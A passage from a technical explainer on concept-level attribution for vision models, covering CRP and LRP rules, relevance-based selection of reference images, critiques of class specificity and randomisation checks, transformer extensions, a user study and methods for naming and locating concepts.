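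They ranked the channels in a layer by adding up each channel's relevance over all positions. They then either set the channels to zero in that order, which they call concept flipping, or started with the channels at zero and restored them, which they call concept insertion. For a detector they recorded the change in the class logit of the chosen box, and for a segmentation model the average change in the logits of the mask. They repeated both tests in about 20 layers of each model and gave each model a single score based on the area over or under the resulting curves. A higher score means that the ranking placed the influential channels earlier.

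Relevance could do well on these tests and still be hard for a person to use. The researchers therefore also measured how much a channel's attribution varies between predictions of the same class, and what percentage of channels is needed to cover 80 per cent of the total attribution. They took both measurements on all predictions in the test data. Each row of the table compares the six rankings on one measure in one model.

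| Measure and model | LRP-z⁺ | LRP-γ | LRP-ε | Gradient | Maximum activation | Mean activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flipping (higher is better), UNet | 4.57 | 4.90 | 4.32 | 4.81 | 3.03 | 2.91 |
| Flipping, DeepLabV3+ | 2.52 | 2.78 | 3.24 | 3.66 | 2.10 | 2.11 |
| Flipping, YOLOv5 | 1.85 | 2.02 | 2.39 | 1.81 | 1.46 | 1.43 |
| Flipping, YOLOv6 | 1.20 | 1.34 | 1.45 | 1.09 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
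| Insertion (higher is better), UNet | 4.96 | 5.54 | 5.18 | 5.65 | 3.72 | 3.63 |
| Insertion, DeepLabV3+ | 2.62 | 2.75 | 3.27 | 3.77 | 2.36 | 2.36 |
| Insertion, YOLOv5 | 2.46 | 2.60 | 2.78 | 2.38 | 2.15 | 2.09 |
| Insertion, YOLOv6 | 1.65 | 1.72 | 1.37 | 1.19 | 1.15 | 1.35 |
| Variation within a class, UNet | 0.47 | 0.66 | 1.12 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.77 |
| Variation, DeepLabV3+ | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
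| Variation, YOLOv5 | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| Variation, YOLOv6 | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Channels for 80% of attribution (%), UNet | 27.2 | 22.2 | 26.6 | 32.5 | 60.5 | 58.7 |
| Channels for 80%, DeepLabV3+ | 42.9 | 34.1 | 37.9 | 42.6 | 63.2 | 52.1 |
| Channels for 80%, YOLOv5 | 53.0 | 41.5 | 35.1 | 37.0 | 68.3 | 54.3 |
| Channels for 80%, YOLOv6 | 21.9 | 17.8 | 22.5 | 27.3 | 44.4 | 49.2 |

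Like LRP, the gradient beat both activation rankings, except on YOLOv6 insertion, where the gradient scored 1.19 and mean activation scored 1.35. The gradient measures how fast the output changes when a channel's activation changes slightly, and it needs none of LRP's special rules. On DeepLabV3+ it beat all three versions of LRP in both tests, and on UNet it came first in insertion and second in flipping. On the two detectors, all three versions beat it. The results are therefore good evidence for ranking channels by how the output depends on them instead of by how active they are, but much weaker evidence for LRP in particular.

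No LRP rule performed best throughout. Dreyer and colleagues observe that the gradient and LRP-ε often cause the steepest change when the first few channels are removed, because they track the model's immediate sensitivity. The γ and z⁺ rules often do better once many channels are missing. They consider γ a good compromise, since it scored reasonably well in the flipping and insertion tests and generally concentrated relevance on few channels.

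Activation gave the steadiest explanations overall, though on UNet mean activation varied more than LRP-z⁺, LRP-γ and the gradient. Activation is probably steady because a channel activates whenever its pattern is present, whether or not the model uses it. Low variation alone therefore does not make a method useful. A method that listed the same channels for every horse would have no variation, but it could not show which horses the model recognised by their riders.

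The scores have two limitations. The UNet segmented images fairly poorly, with an average overlap of 35.1 per cent between predicted and true regions, so its scores describe a network that often drew the wrong mask. Setting a channel to zero can also produce activations in later layers that no photograph would produce.

More importantly for multi-object scenes, the researchers recorded only the output being explained. If some channels matter to every class in the picture, a ranking that put them first would do equally well for "horse" and "person" without showing which class each channel supports. A test of class specificity would have to compare the effect on both outputs in the same photograph.

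### Whether relevance depends on the class

The strongest criticism of LRP is that some of its rules produce almost the same heatmap for every class. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) showed why this happens with the z⁺ rule. Under that rule, the step from one layer to the next is a table of non-negative fractions. A small constructed example shows the effect of many such steps in a row.

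In a hypothetical network of ten identical layers with two units each, every unit passes 80 per cent of its relevance to the unit directly below it and 20 per cent to the other one. Relevance starts at the left-hand unit for "horse" and at the right-hand unit for "person". After one layer, the split between left and right is 80 to 20 for "horse" and 20 to 80 for "person". After ten layers, it is 50.3 to 49.7 for "horse" and 49.7 to 50.3 for "person", so the explanations for the two classes are almost identical.

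If the fractions are instead 1.3 and −0.3, which also add up to one, the difference between the classes grows by 60 per cent at each layer. After ten layers, a starting relevance of 1 has become 55.5 on one side and −54.5 on the other. The classes are easy to tell apart, but the numbers are large and nearly cancel. As before, ignoring negative contributions removes the noise but also much of what distinguishes one class from another.

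Sixt and colleagues prove the general version. Under mild conditions, a long product of non-negative matrices approaches a matrix of rank one, which has the form $C=c\,\gamma^{T}$ for two fixed vectors. Whatever relevance $v$ an analyst starts from,

$$Cv=(\gamma^{T}v)\,c,$$

so the result is always the pattern $c$, and the class can change only its overall strength. Since programs usually rescale a heatmap before displaying it, even that difference disappears.

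They then tested trained networks, including VGG-16 and ResNet-50, on 200 ImageNet pictures. They compared the heatmap for the true class with the heatmap for a random class, using an image similarity measure that equals 1 for identical pictures. The z⁺ rule and several related methods scored very close to 1. Other methods, including the basic LRP rule, scored between 0.4 and 0.8. For one picture, the VGG-16 heatmaps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were practically indistinguishable.

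Mixing rules only partly helped. When VGG-16 used the basic rule in its fully connected layers and a smoother rule in its convolutional layers, the class could change the brightness of broad regions of the heatmap, but not the detail within them. The mixture did not solve the problem in ResNet-50, which has a single fully connected layer. Subtracting the heatmap for all other classes from the heatmap for the chosen class makes the difference visible, but Sixt and colleagues argue that it does not remove the cause of the problem.

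They also suggest that few people had noticed because the standard test pictures show one object each, so a heatmap that always covers the main object looks right. In the show-jumping photograph, a broad change of brightness might separate the horse's head from the rider's helmet, but it would not separate the rider's boot from the horse's flank at the knee, where they are a few pixels apart.

For CRP, the loss of class-specific information should depend on how many layers the relevance has passed through. Relevance reaches a late layer of a classifier after a few steps, so a channel's score there can still depend strongly on the class. In VGG-16, for example, the relevance of the button filters changed sign between "laptop" and "remote control". The negative values also show that the researchers did not use z⁺ in every layer between the logit and those filters. Relevance passes through many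 more layers before it forms a pixel heatmap, so it is safer to use CRP to identify which late channels contributed to "horse" than to read class differences from the heatmap's fine detail. Explanations of a detector that uses z⁺ in every convolutional layer need more caution, although starting from one box still helps keep them near the right object.

### A reply about randomised networks

Sixt and colleagues also used an older check, which randomises a network's weights from the last layer downwards. This destroys what the network has learned, so the heatmap should change, but with many rule-based methods it barely did. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) replied in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that this check is a poor way to rank methods. Several of these researchers helped develop LRP.

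They started from a contradiction between two kinds of test. LRP did badly when they randomised the model's weights, but clearly outperformed gradient methods when they blurred the regions each heatmap marked as important and measured the drop in the model's output. They ran the comparison on the first 1,000 ImageNet validation images with the classifiers ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0.

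One reason for the contradiction is that a noisy method can get an excellent score in the randomisation check without explaining anything, because two heatmaps of random specks have almost nothing in common. Another is that randomising the top of a network leaves much of its behaviour intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of lake, no later layer can use it, and a correct heatmap should leave the lake blank before and after randomisation. In ResNet-34, shortcut connections also carry activations around the randomised layer. After Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer, the class scores still resembled the originals, so a faithful heatmap should have stayed similar too.

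Strong activations also tend to stay important. Suppose every activation in one group is at least ten times as large as any in another group of the same size. By Binder and colleagues' formula, the weaker group has about a 3 per cent chance of contributing more to a unit's output when the weights are random.

Given these arguments, it would be unwise to reject LRP just because its heatmaps stay similar after some of the network's weights are randomised. Binder and colleagues accept that changing the weights should have some effect on an explanation, and would keep the randomisation check as a yes-or-no test. But their arguments don't invalidate comparing the heatmaps for two classes, since the trained network doesn't change. Some similarity between these heatmaps is reasonable because both classes draw on the same active features, but they shouldn't be nearly identical. If "horse" and "person"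 depend on different parts of a photograph, their heatmaps should differ, and an analyst can check this in any multi-object scene by computing both.

Newer work has not settled the question. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) proposes that such heatmaps show which input information a network used, not how much each input mattered. If so, a heatmap could correctly show the rider and still be the wrong basis for a percentage. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of explanation methods, still lists failed sanity checks as a typical result of modifying the backward pass. Its example is guided backpropagation, which keeps only positive values in the backward pass and is not a version of LRP.

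### Vision transformers

Everything so far concerns convolutional networks, but many newer classifiers are vision transformers. These cut the photograph into patches and update each patch by mixing in information from others. The network computes the mixing weights, called attention, for each photograph, whereas a filter's weights are fixed after training. The output of an attention layer is therefore a product of two quantities that both depend on the photograph, and the basic LRP rule provides no way to divide relevance between them.

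According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early versions of LRP for transformers applied LRP rules inside the attention blocks but did not propagate relevance through the small fully connected networks between them. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) extended LRP to attention layers in *AttnLRP*. They tested it on three language models and on vision transformers, and report that it was more faithful than the alternatives they tried. AttnLRP also assigns relevance to units inside the network, which CRP needs.

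*Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses an efficient form of this approach, based on the ε rule. It computes

$$R(x)=x\odot\widetilde{\nabla}_x z,$$

where $z$ is the output to explain, $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry, and $\widetilde{\nabla}_x$ is a gradient with modified steps at the attention, normalisation and activation layers. One backward pass is enough. Because such a calculation can carry negative relevance, Sixt and colleagues' proof for the z⁺ rule does not apply to it. Whether its explanations keep classes apart in a crowded photograph is a matter for experiment.

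*What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) compared explanation methods by masking an image's 196 patches one at a time, once starting from the most important patch and once from the least important. The faithfulness score is the difference between the areas under the two curves. On two-class pictures from Pascal VOC, LRP scored 0.403 and attention rollout scored 0.148. The gap was much smaller on ImageNet, where LRP scored 0.340 and rollout scored 0.269. Rollout multiplies the attention weights across layers without reference to any class, so it cannot give "horse" and "person" different explanations. The larger gap on two-class pictures is consistent with class-specific information mattering most when several objects are present.

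However, AGCAM and BiCAM both beat LRP on the VOC pictures, on ImageNet and on two-class pictures from COCO. On the VOC pictures, AGCAM, which combines attention with gradients, scored 0.427, and BiCAM, the paper's own method, scored 0.463. These experiments masked image patches rather than internal concepts, so they do not repeat the flipping and insertion tests that Dreyer and colleagues ran on convolutional models.

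Conservation is also harder to guarantee in transformers. *HiLRP* (2026) reports that two earlier methods conserve relevance only in designs where every patch can attend to every other. On other designs, they either stop at a layer they don't support or lose relevance without warning. The loss occurs at normalisation layers whose output stays the same when all inputs grow by the same factor. For such a function, the products of input and gradient add up to zero, so a rule based on them passes no net relevance down. The remaining values no longer add up to the class score, so an analyst would be wrong to read them as percentages of it.

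*Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) handles the variety of designs differently. Its method, DynamicLRP, works on the graph of elementary operations that software already records to compute gradients, so it does not need a separate rule for each type of layer. Each operation passes relevance back through the graph once it has received all the relevance due to it. This should make LRP easier to apply to an unfamiliar classifier, but it does not show what the units that receive the relevance represent.

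## Choosing example images by relevance

An analyst who runs CRP on a photograph gets a list of channel numbers, each with a share of the class score and a heatmap. The list may show that channel 222 matters a great deal, and the heatmap may place its relevance around a man's chest. But the analyst doesn't yet know what pattern the channel responds to, and so can't tell whether it helps the model recognise the object or its surroundings.

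The usual solution is to collect other pictures in which the same channel is prominent and look for what they have in common. Achtibat and colleagues did this for a photograph of a man standing in water, which VGG-16 classified as "swimming trunks". They examined the five most relevant channels in the last convolutional layer. Judging by the example pictures, three respond to a person's upper body, skin and hair, and the other two to water. None seems to respond to the trunks. This looks like context bias, which the researchers could not have recognised from channel numbers alone. But this is a single photograph, and channels outside the top five may well respond to the trunks.

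Researchers call these example pictures reference images. The ranking method determines which images an analyst sees, so it can change what the analyst concludes about a channel.

### Two ways to rank pictures

Activation maximisation (ActMax) illustrates a channel with the images that activate it most. Some versions create a new picture by adjusting its pixels until the activation is as high as possible, but people find such pictures harder to interpret than photographs. Achtibat and colleagues therefore choose from an existing dataset. The analyst then needs a rule that turns a channel's grid of activations into a single number. If $a_i(x)$ is the channel's activation at position $i$ for image $x$, the two common choices are

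$$T^{\text{act}}_{\text{sum}}(x)=\sum_i a_i(x),\qquad T^{\text{act}}_{\text{max}}(x)=\max_i a_i(x).$$

Relevance maximisation (RelMax) uses the same two formulas with relevance in place of activation. For a chosen class $y$,

$$T^{\text{rel}}_{\text{sum}}(x\mid y)=\sum_i R_i(x\mid y),\qquad T^{\text{rel}}_{\text{max}}(x\mid y)=\max_i R_i(x\mid y).$$

ActMax selects one set of reference images for each channel because a channel's activation doesn't depend on the class being explained. Its relevance does, so RelMax can select a different set for each class.

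The sum favours pictures in which a pattern covers a large area or occurs many times, while the maximum favours pictures with one strong instance. With ActMax, the wrong choice can select pictures that have little to do with what the network uses the channel for. Channel 323 in a late layer of VGG-16 is used mainly for classes such as "scuba diver", "sea snake" and "tiger shark", and seems to respond to the texture of water. RelMax selected maritime pictures for it with both the sum and the maximum. ActMax also did so with the sum, but with the maximum it mostly selected pictures of dogs' legs with long fur.

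For channel 126, which is used for "bow tie", "neck brace" and "suit", ranking images by summed activation favoured round shapes and orange objects, because a bow tie is small and a picture rarely contains several. The other three rankings selected ties. An analyst who doesn't yet know what a channel responds to can't know how large the pattern is, so they can't tell which version of ActMax to trust.

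Achtibat and colleagues compared the top 8 and top 32 images for the channels in every convolutional layer of VGG-16. Ranking by the sum and ranking by the maximum selected more of the same images under RelMax than under ActMax. RelMax therefore depends less on this arbitrary choice, though a stable selection could still illustrate the channel poorly. When both methods used the sum, the overlap between their selections was below 0.3 on average.

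In one case, the filters' weights supported what RelMax had suggested, providing a check that doesn't depend on LRP. In the first layer of a ResNet trained on bird photographs, channels 38 and 55 both activate most strongly for green, so ActMax makes them look alike. But in a picture with green and yellow areas, relevance was highest on a green patch for channel 38 and on a yellow patch for channel 55. A first-layer filter works directly on red, green and blue values, so the researchers could tell from its weights which colours it responds to. Both filters respond most strongly to green, but channel 38 suppresses red, while channel 55 suppresses blue and so also responds to yellow.

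### From a ranking to a set of masked crops

The full RelMax procedure for one layer has six steps:

1. Choose a class and a set of images.
2. Pass each image through the network, start relevance at the chosen class's logit, and send it back to the layer with LRP.
3. For each channel, add up the relevance over all positions or take the maximum.
4. Sort the images by this number and keep the top $k$. Achtibat and colleagues usually show eight.
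5. Crop each image to the area around the channel's most relevant position.
6. Compute a CRP heatmap for the channel and black out the parts of the crop with little relevance.

The class in the first step can be the image's true label, the model's prediction or any other output. One backward pass per image gives the relevance of every channel in the network, so looking at more channels adds little work. Each additional class needs another backward pass for every image. Processing the ImageNet test set for VGG-16 takes about 30 minutes on one graphics card, according to the documentation of *zennit crp*, a software library by Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues.

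The crop in step five follows the unit's receptive field, the part of the photograph that can affect its activation. LRP can find this area with a rule that gives every connected input an equal share of relevance, whatever its weight or value. Any pixel that receives relevance lies inside the field. In late layers the field can cover most of the photograph, so the procedure also needs a mask. In their examples, the researchers smooth the heatmap and black out everything below 40 per cent of its highest value.

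Without these two steps, reference images can easily mislead. The images selected for one channel included a field of flowers, but the crop and heatmap showed that the channel had responded to red and orange pots near the bottom left corner. Another selection included a bird with a conspicuous red spot on its head, although the channel was responding to the stripes on its breast. Achtibat and colleagues say in a footnote that such pictures had misled them too.

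The heatmap used for masking can start from the channel's own activations, to show where the pattern occurs, or from a class logit, to show where the pattern contributed to that class. For a leather channel in the jumping photograph, the activation heatmap would cover the boots and saddle in proportion to how strongly the channel responded to each. The logit heatmap would give more weight to whichever the model used for "horse". An analyst looking for context bias needs the logit heatmap and should also keep the unmasked image, because a mask that isolates a striped bar hides the horse jumping over it.

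### One channel seen from "horse" and from "person"

The small constructed network with the leather and flank channels can show how the choice of class changes the reference images. Its "horse" score was the value of a saddle unit plus 0.2 times the value of a boot unit. Suppose the network also has a "denim" channel and a second output:

$$\text{person}=\max(0,\ \text{leather}+\text{denim}-4).$$

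The table gives the leather channel's activation and relevance in four pictures. As before, each unit's relevance is divided among its inputs in proportion to their contributions, leaving out the constant.

| Picture | Leather | Flank | Denim | Leather's relevance for "horse" | Leather's relevance for "person" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boots on a shop shelf | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Rider on a horse | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1.60 | 0.60 |
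| Person in boots and jeans | 3 | 0 | 4 | 0.60 | 1.29 |
| Saddled horse without a rider | 2 | 5 | 0 | 1.26 | 0 |

ActMax ranks the image of boots on a shelf first, although the network makes little use of the leather in that image. With $k=2$, RelMax selects the rider on the horse and the saddled horse for "horse", and the person in jeans and the rider on the horse for "person". An analyst would probably call the channel "saddle" after seeing the first pair and "boots" after seeing the second, and each name would describe part of what the channel does.

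The picture of the rider on the horse appears in both selections, so it can't show on its own what the leather contributed to "horse". Some of the channel's relevance came through the saddle unit and some through the boot unit, and separating the two requires a heatmap or a further condition on those units.

Achtibat and colleagues show such selections for two channels in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16. For channel 457, they first ranked pictures by the channel's relevance to each picture's true class, which produced a varied set with a lot of red. They then ranked pictures separately for the three classes to which the channel was most relevant. The pictures for "strawberry" showed red berries, those for "ambulance" red stripes, and those for "hen" the red skin on the bird's head. Channel 209 was relevant to "thimble", "limpkin" (a speckled wading bird) and "chain mail", which share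 a regular pattern of dots. Sorting by class made this shared pattern easier to recognise.

RelMax needs no labels and does not assume that a picture contains only one class, unlike sorting activations by label. The ImageNet examples don't test this advantage much, because most of the pictures show a single main object. Dreyer and colleagues work with crowded scenes, but they use detection and segmentation models rather than classifiers.

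Reference images and heatmaps complement each other. In *L-CRP*, the code repository for the method, Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues report that the segmentation model DeepLabV3+ relied partly on a horizontal bar to segment a horse. They label the concept "blue colour". The reference images presumably showed many kinds of blue things, and only the heatmap for this picture connected the channel to the bar. The repository also shows a UNet using the bicycle to segment a "rider", and the detector YOLOv6 using a kite to detect a person.

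### Confident predictions and large masks

RelMax compares a channel's relevance across images, but the total relevance available in each image depends on the classifier's logit. If a channel accounts for 10 per cent of a "horse" logit of 20 in one photograph and 25 per cent of a logit of 6 in another, its relevance is 2.0 in the first and 1.5 in the second. The first photograph therefore ranks higher, even though the channel accounts for a larger share of the logit in the second.

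Achtibat and colleagues generally recommend this unadjusted ranking. They see favouring confident predictions as an advantage, since a picture the model barely recognises as a horse may not show how it recognises horses. The ranking works less well when an analyst adds pictures from outside the model's usual data. The researchers added ImageNet pictures for their bird classifier because its reference images often showed whole birds of one species with many features in common. The added pictures made the shared pattern easier to spot, but the classifier gave them low scores, so they rarely ranked highly.

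To correct for this, they divide each channel's relevance by the total absolute relevance in its layer:

$$R^{\text{norm}}_c(x\mid y)=\frac{R_c(x\mid y)}{\sum_k |R_k(x\mid y)|}.$$

The result lies between −1 and 1 and does not depend on the size of the score. With this adjustment, the outside pictures appeared more often. However, a picture with almost no evidence for the class can now come first. A picture of a leather sofa might have a "horse" score of 0.1, most of it from the leather channel, and would rank above every real horse. The researchers therefore advise caution when normalising relevance for a class if no labels confirm that the class is in the picture.

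In segmentation models, the size of the mask has a similar effect. L-CRP starts with a relevance of 1 at each pixel in the mask, so the total is ten times larger for a horse that covers 40,000 pixels than for one that covers 4,000. A channel with 5 per cent of the larger total receives 2,000, while a channel with 30 per cent of the smaller total receives only 1,200. Without normalisation, close-ups will tend to dominate the reference images, which could hide context bias because they show little of the surroundings.

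Normalising can also remove what RelMax was meant to add. Sixt and colleagues showed that after many layers of the z⁺ rule, the class affects only the overall strength of the relevance pattern. If that limit held exactly, the relevance of channel $c$ would be $s_y(x)\,p_c(x)$, where only the factor $s_y$ depends on the class. For positive $s_y$, dividing by the layer's total gives

$$\frac{s_y(x)\,p_c(x)}{\sum_k |s_y(x)\,p_k(x)|}=\frac{p_c(x)}{\sum_k |p_k(x)|},$$

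which is the same for "horse" and "person". The two classes would then have identical reference images. Channels 457 and 209 are safe from this problem because Achtibat and colleagues used the ε rule in the fully connected layers above them. Channels much further back are more exposed to it.

It matters whether published reference images were chosen by raw or normalised relevance. The quick-start example in *zennit crp* ranks images without specifying either, so users of the library should check the setting in their version and report it with the images.

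### White strokes, lettering and watermarks

The clearest demonstration of RelMax concerns filter 361 in a late layer of a VGG-16 classifier trained on ImageNet. Achtibat and colleagues came across the filter through a photograph of a safe, in which the heatmap for "safe" highlighted a horizontal band across the middle, where there was a watermark. They added up each channel's relevance within that band and found filter 361 among the most relevant.

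For one unit in the classifier, ActMax selected reference images with thin white lines, such as spider webs and whiskers, while RelMax selected mostly images containing written characters. The selections are consistent, because letters in a white font are made of thin white strokes. The unit responded to thin white lines in general, but the classifier used it mostly to detect writing.

The researchers then set the 20 most relevant filters in the watermark region to zero, one after another, and recorded the model's confidence in its four highest-scoring classes. The watermark had helped, but the model still recognised the safe without those filters, so it must also have used other features. A heatmap alone could not have shown this, because a model can sometimes make the same prediction without the features that received much of the relevance.

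Next they reversed the search and looked for the classes in which filter 361 was most relevant. Several of these classes, including "whistle", "mop", "screw", "mosquito net" and "can opener", had similar watermarks in their pictures. The lettering was often so faint that a person could easily miss it. CRP heatmaps for the filter confirmed that its relevance in these pictures came from the characters. The evidence for these classes is heatmaps and reference images, which is weaker than the evidence for the "safe" class, where they switched filters off.

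The filter also helped the model recognise two other classes by legitimate features. It responded to the whiskers in pictures of pumas and to the web in pictures of spider webs. Deleting the filter would remove the watermark shortcut but could also make the model worse at recognising these two classes. Achtibat and colleagues suggest a correction only for the classes that rely on the watermark.

A watermark channel and a boot channel raise the same difficulty, although a watermark is not a companion object in the way a rider is. Either channel can be called biased only with respect to a particular class, and RelMax supplies example images for each pair of channel and class.

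### A test with people and a black border

Reference images are only useful if people can draw correct conclusions from them. Achtibat and colleagues tested this in September 2022 with participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, who needed no knowledge of AI.

The researchers fine-tuned two VGG-16 classifiers on ImageNet. For one, every training picture had a 10-pixel black border, so the border carried no information about the class. For the other, only pictures from 30 randomly chosen classes had the border, and the model learned to use it. Participants saw explanations for pictures with the border and had to decide whether the border had influenced the prediction.

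Five groups of 25 people took part. One group saw CRP heatmaps and RelMax reference images. The others saw ordinary heatmaps from LRP, Grad-CAM, SHAP or Integrated Gradients, four established methods that attribute a prediction to parts of the input. The true positive rate in the table is the share of correct answers when the border had influenced the model, and the true negative rate is the share when it had not. Guessing would give 50 per cent for both.

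| Explanation | True positive rate (%) | True negative rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CRP with RelMax | 89.1 ± 2.4 | 72.6 ± 3.4 |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9 ± 3.3 | 52.6 ± 3.8 |
| Integrated Gradients | 53.7 ± 3.8 | 49.7 ± 3.8 |

CRP with RelMax was significantly more accurate than each of the other methods (p < 0.0008). Grad-CAM came second and Integrated Gradients came last. Participants using CRP with RelMax still blamed the border in about 27 per cent of the cases in which it had played no part, compared with about 47 per cent for those using Grad-CAM. With every method, the border's influence was easier to notice than to rule out, so an analyst who uses such explanations to look for context bias should expect false alarms.

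Participants were poor judges of their own performance. The Integrated Gradients group reported the highest confidence, about 77 per cent, although its answers were little better than guesses. The CRP group reported about 76 per cent and gave its explanations the lowest clarity rating, perhaps because they contained much more information than a single heatmap. The LRP and Integrated Gradients heatmaps had the highest clarity ratings.

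The study supports using CRP and RelMax together. No group saw CRP heatmaps with ActMax images, so the results don't show how much RelMax contributed. The task was also easier than finding context bias, because participants knew which artefact to look for, and the border was always in the same place and wasn't part of any object. An analyst looking at the jumping photograph isn't told to suspect the boots. The study did not include multi-object scenes like this one.

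### When one channel carries several patterns

RelMax shows how a model uses a channel, but it can't turn a polysemantic channel, which has several meanings, into one with a single meaning. Channel 350 of VGG-16 is polysemantic. Its strongest activation came from an ambulance, and eight of the ten classes that activate it most on average are vehicles, but the other two are "banana" and "artichoke". The top three classes by relevance are "alligator", "limousine" and "crocodile".

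Achtibat and colleagues conclude that the network uses the channel for coarse texture and the colour grey, and that reptile scales are one of its main uses. The bananas and artichokes have a similar texture but much stronger colours. In the top alligator picture, the channel is the second most relevant in its layer, with 5.1 per cent of the absolute relevance. RelMax therefore showed more clearly how the network uses the channel, but the network still uses it for both reptiles and limousines. Choosing "alligator" or "limousine" as the class would probably separate these two uses.

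Choosing example images by their relevance to one class doesn't help if a channel responds to two patterns and both are relevant to that class. A channel that the researchers call "animal in dry grassland" was relevant for "leopard", and its heatmap covered both the cat and the vegetation behind it. In the layer below, channels for leaves, grass and straw contributed most, and a channel for spots contributed less. The channel represents both the object and the context, so no set of reference images for "leopard" would separate the two.

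The opposite problem occurs when several channels share one pattern. If a rider's influence is spread over ten channels with 3 per cent of the relevance each, none stands out in the ranking, although together they account for 30 per cent. An analyst who looks only at the top few channels could then miss the bias. In Achtibat and colleagues' experience, concepts are more distinct in more accurate models, and in networks like VGG than in ResNets. They also show cases they could not interpret well, such as a "koala" prediction where four of the top five channels were located on the animal's face, but the reference images did not reveal what the channels responded to there.

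### Directions in place of channels

When single channels are hard to interpret, an analyst can treat directions, or weighted combinations of channels, as the concepts instead. Relevance extends to them quite easily. Take the activations of all channels at one position as a vector $a$, and let $c_i$ be the relevance of channel $i$ per unit of activation, so that $R_i=a_i c_i$. For any set of perpendicular directions $u_k$ of length one that spans the space,

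$$\sum_i R_i=a^{T}c=\sum_k (u_k^{T}a)(u_k^{T}c).$$

Each term on the right is the relevance of one direction, and the total is unchanged. Suppose two channels have activations of 3 and 1, and $c_i$ is 0.5 for both. Their relevances are then 1.5 and 0.5. The direction that weights both channels equally has a relevance of 2.0, and the perpendicular direction has zero. Two apparent concepts can therefore be one, at least in this image. RelMax still works, because an analyst can rank images by a direction's relevance just as by a channel's.

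Choosing the directions is difficult. One approach, concept activation vectors, starts from a concept the analyst already has in mind, such as "rider". The analyst collects pictures with and without riders, fits a linear classifier that separates their activations, and uses the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. This gives the direction a name from the start, but the approach is hard to use for detecting context bias. Most pictures of riders also contain horses, so the "rider" direction may partly be a horse direction. To separate the two, the analyst would need pictures of riders without horses and horses without riders, which biased datasets lack.

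Relevant subspace methods find groups of directions that receive a lot of relevance for a model's prediction. Some versions also favour groups that are relevant in different pictures. These methods need no labelled concepts, and they ignore variation that the model doesn't use. But the directions depend on the class and on the pictures chosen for the analysis. If riders and horses always appear together in those pictures, the method may not separate them.

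PURE keeps the channel but sorts its reference images into groups, each representing one meaning of the channel. For each image, it computes how much each unit in the layer below contributed to the channel, then groups images with similar contributions. For channel 350, reptile scales and car bodies might well depend on different lower units, in which case PURE would separate them even without class labels. The leopard channel is harder to split, because if every image contains both the spots and the grass, the lower units will contribute in much the same way each time and the images will form a single group.

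A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that learns to rebuild the activations from a long list of directions while using only a few at a time:

$$a=b+\sum_k z_k d_k+e .$$

Here $d_k$ are the learned directions, $z_k$ their strengths (mostly zero), $b$ a constant and $e$ the part the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. There can be many more directions than channels, so patterns that share a channel can have separate directions. Multiplying both sides by $c$ gives each direction a relevance of $z_k\,d_k^{T}c$. The constant and the error also receive relevance, so the directions may not account for the whole class score. An analyst who reports that riders account for 30 per cent of the score should also report the error's share.

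Sparse autoencoders are usually trained to reproduce activations without regard to class. An easily interpreted direction, like a strongly active channel, may therefore play no part in recognising horses. Relevance is needed to identify the directions the model uses, and reference images to interpret them. PURE and relevant subspaces use relevance, or something close to it, to choose concepts, while with concept activation vectors and sparse autoencoders, relevance is applied after the concepts are chosen.

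### Naming concepts automatically

Naming hundreds of channels by eye is slow, and a sparse autoencoder may have many times more directions. People may also name the same pictures differently. Several methods therefore generate names automatically. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) distinguishes them by the data they need. Network Dissection and INVERT match a channel's activations to existing annotations, which requires a large annotated dataset. CLIP-Dissect avoids this by using a multimodal model, which processes both pictures and text, to generate approximate labels. MILAN trains a model to describe reference images in words, and Achtibat and colleagues mention it as a possible addition to their own method.

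SemanticLens itself compares concepts through embeddings of their example images. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model assigns to a picture so that pictures with similar content have similar lists. If the same model also embeds text, an analyst can average the embeddings $E(x_i)$ of a channel's $k$ reference images and choose the label $t$ whose embedding is closest:

$$\hat t=\arg\max_t\ \cos\Big(\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}E(x_i),\ E(t)\Big).$$

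This lets users search thousands of channels for "rider" or "watermark" without looking at each one. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* focuses on single neurons but notes that the approach also applies to sparse autoencoders.

The quality of an automatically generated channel name is limited by the example images used to produce it. Names based on images chosen by activation would probably describe filter 361 as "thin white lines" and miss the watermarks. Images chosen by RelMax would be more likely to produce "text", but a channel would then need a separate name for each class it contributes to.

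Cropping matters even more when a program labels the channels than when a person does. Suppose a channel relevant to "horse" responds to leather saddles and boots. Nearly all of its full reference images would contain horses, so the closest label might be "horse riding" or simply "horse", and an analyst who trusted that label would wrongly count the channel as evidence from the horse itself. Masked crops avoid this problem, but they are mostly black, and multimodal models are trained on ordinary photographs, so their labels for the crops may be less reliable. It is therefore sensible to label both versions and inspect the channels whose two labels differ.

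## Measuring how much of a concept lies outside the object

An analyst can't tell from even a reliable label such as "brown" whether a channel is context for "horse", because the channel may respond to the horse's coat in one picture and to a wooden fence in the next. Position is easier to measure, because once someone has marked where the horse is, a program can add up how much of the channel's heatmap lies outside that area.

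Dreyer and colleagues call the result a context score. It is the fraction of a concept's positive attribution that falls outside the object, averaged over $n$ images:

$$C_i=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{\sum_{p,q}a^+_{(p,q,i)}(x_j)\,\bar m_{(p,q)}(x_j)}{\sum_{p,q}a^+_{(p,q,i)}(x_j)}.$$

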